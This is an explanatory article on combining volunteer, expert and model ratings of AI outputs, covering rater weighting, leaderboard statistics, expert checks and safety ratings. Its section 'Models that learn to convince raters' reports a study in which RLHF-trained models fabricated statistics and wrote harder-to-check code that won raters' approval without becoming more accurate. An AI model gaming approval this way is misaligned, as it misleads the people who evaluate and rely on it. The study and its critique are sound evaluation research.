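Majority voting gives the first set of labels. Mia matches them on 87 of the 100 answers, and Noah and Omar on 79 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 87%, 79% and 79%. A vote from someone with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the label they chose by p / (1 − p), which is 6.7 for Mia and 3.8 for each of the others. On the 13 answers where Mia is outvoted, the odds that Noah and Omar are right are about 2.1 to 1 (3.76² / 6.69), or a probability of 68%.

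The software now treats Noah and Omar as 68% likely to be right on those answers, instead of certainly right, and adjusts the other answers in the same way. The new accuracy estimates are 85% for Mia and 74% each for Noah and Omar. Further rounds widen the gap. In the seventh, Mia becomes more likely than not to be right on the 13 disputed answers. The estimates eventually settle at 90% for Mia and 70% each for Noah and Omar, with Mia 62% likely to be right when she disagrees with both of them. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure".

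The final labels are the same as Mia's. If the estimates are correct, changing the 13 disputed labels corrects about eight and makes about five wrong, which raises overall accuracy from 87% to 90%. The gain would usually be larger if some people in the group clicked at random.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the resulting table a rater's confusion matrix. For example, a volunteer might flag 60% of false answers and only 2% of true ones. If 10% of all answers are false, an answer this volunteer flags has a 77% chance of being false, and one they leave unflagged has a 4% chance. A single accuracy figure would not show that this volunteer's flags deserve much more trust than those of someone who flags everything.

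Volunteers don't need to rate every answer. *Data coding models*, a page in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, calls the extension to missing ratings relatively straightforward. But three votes are too few to reveal much about a volunteer's accuracy. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* reports that the standard procedure often produces implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1. A volunteer with an estimated accuracy of 100% can outvote any number of volunteers with lower estimates. A simple precaution is to add one imaginary correct rating and one imaginary wrong rating to each person's record, so that eight correct ratings out of eight give an estimate of 90%.

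### When the method mistakes a minority view for error

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that, given an item's true label, raters make mistakes independently of one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification of reality, though a very useful one. When raters share a misconception, the method still treats their agreement as independent evidence.

This method would penalise the volunteer who recognised the myth about brains. The other three always agree with each other, so the first round estimates their accuracy at 100% and hers at 90%. Every later round produces the same estimates, and the method counts her ten correct flags as errors. Giving her a known-answer item about the myth would have worked better.

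Questions of judgment carry a similar risk. If 80% of the raters come from one country and find a joke harmless, while the other 20% recognize a local insult in it, the method will treat the smaller group as unreliable. Their ratings will then count for less on other answers too, including those where their knowledge would have helped.

Simple majorities can also represent some groups slightly better than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators' labels with the combined labels in a dataset and found average agreement of 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The typical variation within each group was about five times as large as the gap between them, so race is a poor predictor of how closely any one annotator agrees with the combined labels. Differences by gender and political views were not statistically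 significant.

A volunteer who disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily right. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), which studies judgments of offensive text, says that only some disagreement comes from people who are better informed or belong to the group a text might harm. Before trusting weighted ratings, an organiser should look at what the lowest-weighted volunteers disagreed about. Errors scattered over easy items suggest carelessness, but if the disagreements are concentrated on one subject or language, someone who knows it should review them.

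### Turning votes into Bradley-Terry scores

A leaderboard of models combines votes on different pairs of systems. Raw win rates would mislead, because a model that faces weak opponents wins more often. Chatbot Arena has used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts each vote from the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. If A beats B in 60% of votes, its odds are 1.5 to 1 and its strength is 0.41 higher (ln 1.5). If B beats C in 70% of votes, its odds are 2.33 to 1. The model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C by 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time, even if no one has compared them. When people have compared all three, the software picks the strengths that make the whole set of votes most probable. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, one number per system can't represent all three results,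 so the scores are a compromise between them.

Arena showed some pairs more often than others, particularly those whose results were still uncertain. Chiang and colleagues therefore weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of being shown, so that frequently shown pairs didn't dominate the scores. To include ties, Arena counted each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. It then rescaled the strengths to the familiar scores of 1,000 or more, which doesn't change the order of the models.

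The scores need confidence intervals because another set of votes would have produced slightly different scores. The bootstrap can estimate these intervals by repeatedly drawing votes at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores each time. Chiang and colleagues also tested "sandwich" intervals, which use a formula that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe voters exactly. They chose the sandwich intervals because these were narrower in large samples.

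Arena's published rank for a model was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above that model's own.

| Model | Interval | Models entirely above it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,240–1,260 | None | 1 |
| Q | 1,235–1,255 | None | 1 |
| R | 1,225–1,238 | P | 2 |
| S, with few votes | 1,190–1,290 | None | 1 |

P and Q share first place because the votes don't clearly show which is better. S also ranks first, although the middle of its interval is below P's, because it has too few votes to rule out that it is the best. Chiang and colleagues designed the rule to avoid ranking a model too low, so it can rank a model too high when its score is uncertain.

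Telling two closely matched models apart takes many votes. If users prefer one model 55% of the time, about 400 direct votes between the two bring the margin of error down to the size of its lead. If they prefer it 51% of the time, this takes about 9,600 votes.

A ranking can become stable while the scores behind it are still uncertain. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which ranked systems that read Indian languages aloud, set a target correlation of 0.95 with the order from the full data. Five systems needed about 200 raters to reach it and seven needed about 100, but at those numbers the average score interval was still 17 points wide for the five and 21 for the seven. The target is stricter for a shorter list, which would explain why five systems needed more raters. Swapping two neighbouring systems lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems but only to 0.96 with seven.

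### When two votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model came first. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the search may miss an even smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

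They applied the method to votes from four crowdsourced leaderboards and from MT-bench, which has 80 prepared questions and human judges the paper describes as experts. The last column uses ranks based on bootstrap intervals and counts any change in which models share first place.

| Leaderboard | Votes | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change who holds first place by interval |
|---|---|---|---|
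| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| WebDev Arena (building web apps) | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 (0.2%) | 25 (0.1%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Upsets like these have a large effect in the Bradley-Terry model. A loss with a predicted probability of 5% pulls the loser's estimated strength down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent (0.95 against 0.5).

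The result holds for the worst possible choice of two votes to remove. When Huang and colleagues removed 287 times as many at random, or 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards, the top model on each stayed first every time. The finding means that the two leading versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, not that two careless voters are likely to decide the ranking or that a weak model could reach the top this way. Price, speed or results on a user's own tasks were better grounds for choosing between the two than their order.

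Tiny margins at the top also occur in rankings of things other than chatbots and in rankings without human voters. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games swapped the top two NBA teams, and removing 9 of 49,938 judgments swapped the top two models in a version of Chatbot Arena with a language model as judge. The two-vote figure for Chatbot Arena comes from votes cast in the time of GPT-4. Arena has collected tens of millions of votes since, so that figure doesn't describe its current leaderboard. More votes will reduce the random error, but laboratories can always release two models that people like equally well.

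Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions made MT-bench more stable. The evidence that the judges helped is weak, because MT-bench was also fairly stable when a language model judged it, and changing the top score then took 40 of 2,400 judgments. MT-bench also compared only six models. Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity depends on the gap in scores, so a leaderboard with few models and a clear leader will be stable whoever votes.

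They recommend asking voters how confident they are and running the check before publishing a ranking. The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. It also identifies which votes to inspect, but deleting them for being unusual would amount to choosing the winner. GPT-5.1 classified both of the Arena votes as untypical of what users would prefer, but an untypical preference can still be honest. An organiser who finds a near-tie should publish it as a tie.

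### When to keep the spread of ratings

Some uses do not need a single label. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) describes the simplest alternative, a soft label, which records the share of votes for each option. If three of five volunteers call a reply rude, the soft label is 60% rude and 40% not rude.

Soft labels suit the training of reward models on matters of taste. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a reward model trained on the soft label reaches its lowest loss when it scores A higher by 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance that A is preferred. With a majority label, the same vote counts as a clear win for A, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. Training then pushes the predicted chance far above 60%.

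The spread can also identify hard items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators judged each model response, and all five agreed on only about 25% of them. When a language model judged the responses with a yes or no, it scored 0.93 where the annotators fully agreed and 0.755 where they agreed least. The paper concludes that disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty. Part of the drop may instead come from the labels used to score the model, which are less certain when the annotators disagree.

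A spread based on three votes is coarse. If 60% of the public prefers A, three random volunteers will be unanimous 28% of the time, and in almost a quarter of those cases they will all prefer B. This is another reason to collect ten ratings per item for a small sample of items.

Some tasks need a single result, such as deciding whether to delete a message, deciding whether to accept a translation, or answering a factual question. Even then, the organiser should store each person's rating and calculate the label from those ratings. Someone who later wants a stricter threshold, or suspects that the majority was wrong, can then recalculate the labels without asking the volunteers to rate the outputs again.

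Individual ratings can reveal a person's views, particularly on subjects such as hate speech. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), a paper on models that predict each annotator's judgments separately, warns that this threatens anonymity when the group is small. It also warns that developers could use individual ratings to find annotators who often disagree with the majority and exclude their perspectives. A volunteer project should replace usernames with random codes before it publishes individual ratings. For languages or groups with only a few raters, it should publish only the vote shares.

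## Checking volunteers against experts on answer quality

Weighting and averaging can't remove a mistake that most volunteers make. To find such mistakes, an organiser has to ask experts to judge the same answers. Their time is expensive, so they usually rate only a sample.

### Designing the check

A sound check has five steps:

1. Draw the sample at random from all the ratings the project uses. A sample of disputed answers would make volunteers look worse than they are, and a sample of unanimous ratings would make them look better.
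2. Hide the volunteers' ratings and the models' names from the experts, and shuffle the order of the answers.
3. Have at least two experts rate every item separately, and state what their expertise is.
4. Let them look up facts, run code and say when they can't judge an item.
5. Compare how often volunteers agree with each expert with how often the experts agree with each other.

Suppose volunteers agree with an expert on 75% of pairs. If two experts agree with each other on 77%, a volunteer matches an expert nearly as often as a second expert does. If the experts agree on 95%, they reliably see something that volunteers miss.

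Experts who can see a vote tend to judge whether it is defensible, which is easier than deciding which answer is better. On *SciArena* (2025), a site where people compare models' answers about scientific literature, reviewers checked 133 votes from the scientific community. They classed 98 as clearly reasonable, 23 as acceptable although another vote could also be justified, and 12 as incorrect. Reviewers had to know the vote to classify it this way. When two answers are about equally good, any vote would count as at least acceptable. The 9% classed as incorrect is therefore an estimate of the share of indefensible votes, and experts choosing without seeing the votes would probably have disagreed with more of them. With only 133 votes checked, the true share of indefensible votes could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

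Measuring agreement between volunteers and experts also requires asking both groups the same question. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five licensed physicians and ten laypeople, all paid, judge models' answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand and how trustworthy they seemed. It was sensible to give the groups different questions, but their ratings can't be used to calculate an agreement rate.

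Some disagreement would occur even if volunteers and experts had the same preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of model answers after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If people have a stable preference but pick the other answer at random 20% of the time, they will repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An expert who had the same preferences and never slipped would then agree with them 80% of the time. The repeated items described earlier can show how much of the disagreement between volunteers and experts comes from such slips.

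At four minutes per item, an expert needs about 11 hours to judge 160 items. If agreement is around 75%, that sample gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points. A sample of 400 reduces the margin to 4 points but takes 27 hours per expert.

### Chatbot Arena's check

Chiang and colleagues followed most of these steps. They randomly selected 160 "battles", each consisting of a user's prompt, two models' answers and the user's vote. Each battle compared GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, whose fields the paper doesn't give. They judged the answers blind, checked facts with tools such as search engines and took an average of three to five minutes per battle.

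Both users and experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo, but users chose it less often than either expert did.

| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate | Arena users | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| Against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Users agreed with the experts 72.8% to 83.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the Llama battles and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the experts' disagreements to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the remaining gap between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

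The raw agreement is high partly because everyone chose GPT-4-Turbo most of the time. Someone who always picked it would have agreed with Expert 1 on 89.4% of the Llama battles, compared with 72.8% for the users. They would also have agreed with the experts more often than the users did in the other three comparisons. Users couldn't have done this, because Arena hides the models' names, but it shows that high agreement is easy to reach when one model is much stronger.

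Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Chiang and colleagues report no kappas, but their percentages allow a rough calculation if each vote has only two outcomes. For users and Expert 1 on the Llama battles, chance agreement is 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.746. Kappa is then (0.728 − 0.746) / (1 − 0.746) = −0.07, which means they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. The same arithmetic gives the other values in this table.

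| Who is compared | Llama battles: agreement | Implied kappa | GPT-3.5 battles: agreement | Implied kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and Expert 1 | 72.8% | −0.07 | 73.8% | 0.20 |
| Users and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 0.18 | 83.1% | 0.42 |
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 89.8% | 0.51 | 79.4% | 0.16 |

These kappas are only illustrative. Users could also vote for a tie or call both answers bad, and the paper doesn't explain how the percentages account for these votes. It is also unclear whether there were 160 battles in total or 160 per pair of models. Even with 160 per pair, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The lopsided results also lower kappa, but the weaker model's rare wins matter because, as *PairPref* puts it, "agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions".

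In the Llama battles, the experts agreed with each other far more than with users, which suggests that users missed something. In the GPT-3.5 battles, users agreed with Expert 2 more often than Expert 1 did, so these battles don't clearly show that users were worse than a second expert.

In the Llama battles, GPT-4-Turbo's average win rate was about 88% among experts and 81% among users. User error might explain the difference. Replacing 18% of the experts' choices with coin tosses would have lowered their average to 81%. But the users may instead have had reasons that the experts couldn't see, such as wanting a short reply.

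The check supports using many votes to conclude that GPT-4-Turbo was better than either opponent, but it doesn't justify treating a single vote as an expert's label. It also doesn't test whether users can rank two models of nearly equal strength, which is often necessary to decide first place on a leaderboard.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later found somewhat lower agreement, using 12,652 votes from users of a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. Three expert annotators judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties. This would correspond to a kappa of 0.36 if both groups had split their choices evenly between the two answers. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users were not voting at random, but they don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. They argue that only the person who wrote a prompt knows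 what it was meant to achieve. An expert can therefore be more confident in overruling a user about a date than about which holiday plan suits that user.

### Errors in facts, code and mathematics

Volunteers are most likely to miss errors that look plausible. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations that users had rated. Of the 12 responses that contained factual claims, 9 had at least one error. Many errors were slightly wrong figures or invented books attributed to real authors. In two cases, users picked the option with the most mistakes. One user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

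Nine out of twelve comes from too small a sample to estimate how often models make mistakes, but the errors show why an expert needs time to look things up. Some were "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources repeat, so an expert may have to trace a number back to its origin.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how experts checked a system that answered questions about research papers. One tested whether an answer came from a paper's text or its figures, then opened the paper to see whether the system had cited the right sections. Another noticed that an answer was illogical because it combined two states that can't occur together. A volunteer who asked the question because they didn't know the subject could hardly have made these checks. Most of the experts preferred a system to admit that it lacked information instead of guessing,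 and one worried that believable made-up answers would mislead the general public.

Code presents a similar problem, although volunteers can run it. In a pilot study for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, using simple inputs. A program can pass such tests and still fail on very large numbers or an empty list.

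Trying a few cases is just as risky in mathematics. Suppose a model claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A volunteer who tries 1, 2 and 10 gets 43, 47 and 151, all prime. The claim holds for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, which gives 41 × 41. Someone trained in mathematics would ask for a proof instead of trying more examples.

For these subjects, an organiser can give volunteers the tools experts use, such as a box for running code, a reference answer or links to sources. Volunteers without the tools or time should be able to skip the accuracy question and still say which answer they found clearer.

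### The pull of length, formatting and citations

People who can't check an answer may judge it by visible features such as length. Miroyan and colleagues found that users tended to prefer longer answers. In their Bradley-Terry analysis, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for prompts that asked for a simple fact, where extra text is less useful.

Users also favoured answers with more citations, whether or not these supported the text. The coefficient was 0.285 for claims with supporting citations and 0.273 for claims with irrelevant ones. A language model labelled the relevance of citations in about 800 conversations, so some labels are probably wrong. The results are also correlations, so they don't prove that adding an irrelevant link makes an answer win, but they suggest that many users don't open the links.

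Arena adjusts for style by adding length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, the chance that A beats B becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …)))

As before, a and b are the models' strengths. Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each g is the estimated effect of that feature on the vote. The software estimates the strengths and effects together from the votes. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models by strength alone, as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

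*What Wins a Vote?* applied this method to the French votes from compar:IA. When the analysis included only formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. If a ranking were not adjusted for formatting, such an advantage would add 30 points (400 × log₁₀ 1.19) to the model's score, on a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds.

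Adjusting for formatting moved mistral-large-2512 from 3rd place to 24th and gpt-5.3 from 45th to 27th. When the analysis also included length, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places from their unadjusted ranks. The advantage from bold text fell to 11%, because answers with a lot of bold text differ in other ways too.

An adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. A model may write more when it has more useful things to say. If a long answer wins because of its content, the adjustment can attribute the win to length and then penalise every model that writes long answers. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted French ranking measured capability better. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. Comparing them lets readers see which models depend heavily on presentation.

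An experiment could separate the effects of content and presentation more cleanly. The organiser would remove the bold text and headings from a random half of the same answers and see how the votes changed. To test the effect of confidence, an editor could add or remove phrases such as "I'm certain" without changing the facts. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that found people approve flawed answers when they are assertive, flattering or long.

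### Models that learn to convince raters

These weaknesses could become more serious when developers train models on people's approval. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate.

They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests.

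The raters were paid and had relevant skills. Thirty-five native English speakers from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

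| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

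The outputs were barely more accurate after RLHF, although raters approved of them more often. In the first row, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

Before RLHF, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because its "statement and statistics" seemed to support it, but the model had made up the statistics. The model's programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. Less effort doesn't explain the result, because raters used the full three minutes for questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after it.

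The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. Raters had only three minutes, so they had to search for the relevant parts, much as a volunteer might skim a long source. The study doesn't show how well the same people would have done without a time limit.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the claim that ordinary RLHF produced this behaviour. In their full account, published by ICLR Blogposts, they report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages. Training therefore gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly and strongly rewarded it for sounding correct.

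Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on Chatbot Arena votes, but supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward increased. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy still did not fall as the reward increased. The original result may therefore be partly due to the older model or the lack of reasoning.

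The critics did not repeat the training for programs or the other reward model, and they had no human raters. Their critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, but not the finding that skilled, paid people accepted most of the wrong answers when these came with consistent arguments and invented evidence. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

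An organiser can test how well volunteers resist such answers by adding some persuasive wrong ones to the sample. The organiser should score these separately from the random items, because combining them would distort the estimate of ordinary accuracy. If volunteers accept most of the wrong answers, they might do better with more time, sources or a second person's objection.

### When crowds and experts look for different things

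Volunteers and experts can disagree even when neither has missed a fact. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how three experts, paid crowdworkers and language models judged 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote the supportive replies, so the study didn't test ratings of model outputs.

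The raters answered 21 questions from four frameworks, such as whether a reply validated someone's feelings. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa. The median across the questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts' median rating. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but its table supports 0.33.)

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, someone replied "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap with the experts.

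But in one dataset, which included ratings from the people receiving support, crowdworkers matched those ratings better than experts did on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that both groups may simply have been generous. Still, a project needs experts to judge whether a reply follows good counselling practice, but should ask the recipients whether it comforts them.

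Experts and laypeople can also share a preference. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated language models' answers above those written by licensed therapists, so laypeople who prefer a model's clear and encouraging answer don't necessarily do so because they lack expertise. The ratings don't measure whether the advice would help, and some participants doubted that it would work in therapy.

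*Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) compared survey statements written by a language model with versions that a language model had pretested. Prolific participants had mixed preferences, while experts favoured the original statements, which they found clearer and more specific. An organiser who asked only the participants might have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

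### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of answers in the time an expert takes to rate a few dozen. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' median rating with a median kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers. Part of Gemini's advantage may come from better instructions, since its prompt included worked examples while most of the human raters had little or no training.

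Chiang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the sampled battles, and its verdicts matched the experts' 76.3% to 81.0% of the time. The same rough calculation as before gives kappas of about 0.23 to 0.30, within the range for users and experts. GPT-4 chose GPT-4-Turbo in about 79% of the battles against each opponent, less often than the experts did, so there was no sign that it favoured a closely related model.

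How a study treats ties can change the result. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a language model's choices with those of three volunteers, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 comparisons per language. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. When neither the model nor the volunteer called a tie, they chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time. They picked opposite winners in the other 7% to 12%, although the paper concludes that they disagreed only about what counted as a tie. With one volunteer per language, the study can't show whether the model agreed with people as well as people agree with each other.

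Models share biases, so adding more of them doesn't amount to adding independent raters. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three models agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80%. All three favoured the second answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time, while people chose it almost exactly half the time. An organiser can detect this bias by having the model judge each pair in both orders, and can record a tie when the model prefers a different answer the second time.

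Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, found a larger gap between models' agreement with each other and their agreement with people. The models judged whether later astronomy papers had answered earlier research questions. On 90 items, leading models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, but the five models tested agreed with a professional annotator at only 0.17 to 0.26. Anyone who took the models' agreement with each other as proof of accuracy would have greatly overestimated their reliability.

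A language model is most useful for finding items that an expert should check, such as those where its rating differs from that of most volunteers. Experts should also check a random sample of the rest, because a model and a crowd can both rate the same long, confident and wrong answer above a correct one.

### When experts disagree too much

In Mao's study, the professional annotator and a second careful person labeled the items independently, and their kappa was only 0.17. Every model matched the professional at least as well as the second person did. Mao blames the label definitions, such as the boundary between "answered" and "partially addressed", and recommends measuring human agreement before scoring any other rater against it.

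When experts agree only weakly with each other, comparing volunteers with them reveals less about the volunteers' accuracy. Suppose two experts agree on 60% of pairs, each pair has a correct answer, and the experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Each expert is then right about 72% of the time (0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60). A volunteer who was right about every pair would match either expert on only about 72% of them and could look mediocre.

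If the confidence interval for the experts' kappa includes zero, the organiser shouldn't use their ratings to score volunteers. If kappa is higher, the organiser can limit the comparison to items where the experts agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, all three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of pairs. Those pairs would be a more reliable standard, but they are probably also easier to judge, so the organiser should report how many pairs the comparison excludes.

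Experts can also agree more on some questions than on others. In Kumar and colleagues' study, pairs of experts had kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.26 to 0.62 on whether it conveyed an understanding of those experiences. An organiser could check volunteers against experts on the first question and rewrite the second.

It also helps if experts exchange their evidence after rating the answers separately. If one shows the other a source and they then agree, their dispute was about a fact, and their joint answer can serve as the standard. If they accept the same facts but still prefer different answers, the organiser should keep both judgments. A third expert could break the tie, but asking more of the intended readers would show more about which answer they prefer.

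## Rating safety: volunteers, crowdworkers and experts

Who counts as an expert on safety depends on what "unsafe" means. A rater may have to decide whether an answer broke a written rule, whether it offends or harms a group of people, or whether it would help someone cause serious harm. These questions require different knowledge, but a form with a single "unsafe" button combines them.

| Question | Example | Who can judge it |
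|---|---|---|
| Did the answer break a rule? | A chatbot must give a crisis number to anyone who mentions suicide, and this one didn't | Anyone who has learned the rule; in borderline cases, the people who maintain it |
| Does it offend or harm a group? | A joke relies on a stereotype about an ethnic minority | Members of that group; sometimes a historian or linguist who recognises a coded reference |
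| Would it help someone cause serious harm? | An answer gives technical details about a poison | A specialist who knows whether the details are correct and how hard they are to find elsewhere |

An expert on one question can be a layperson on another. Someone who writes content rules for an AI company knows what the rules say about medical advice, but may not know whether a particular dose is safe. A pharmacist can judge the dose but may miss an insult that members of the targeted group would recognise.

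Tone is a particularly unreliable sign of danger, because an alarming answer may contain nothing useful to someone planning harm, and a dull one may supply the one detail they lacked. Volunteers can report that an answer deals with a dangerous subject, but a specialist has to decide how much it would help such a person. Asking a thousand people to rate dangerous instructions would also distribute them, so the project should then stop showing the answer to other volunteers.

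### Agreement on broken rules

Much of the early evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 such attempts from paid crowdworkers. The crowdworkers scored their own success, and other people reviewed a sample of the conversations. The raters often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded.

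Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind gave raters narrower questions in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They divided good behaviour into 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow. Paid participants tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, and raters judged whether it had. Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of attempts. Using separate rules at least lets an organiser see which one raters disagree about.

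*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines why annotators depart from "gold-standard" labels. It infers which rules each annotator seems to follow and compares them with the rules behind those labels. Some annotators had judged the whole conversation when their task was to judge only the model's response, a mistake that clearer instructions can correct. If a user makes a threat and the model refuses to help, for example, the conversation contains a threat but the response may be safe.

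Other annotators had found gaps in the policy. Some objected when a model deflected a harmful remark without challenging it, and others objected when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The gold labels treat deflection as safe, but the paper accepts that the policy is ambiguous and that these annotators have a point. Training them to match the gold labels would raise agreement but would not settle what the policy should require.

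Detailed rules can produce high agreement among people with relevant training. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six mental health clinicians rate 90 conversations between a language model playing a person seeking support and another acting as a chatbot. Three clinicians rated each conversation separately, without knowing which chatbot it involved. They rated five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it should have. A form with 30 specific items determined each rating, based on the most serious fault.

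Alpha was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82. The published counts imply that pairs of clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance. All three agreed on 74.7% of the ratings and split two to one on 25.1%.

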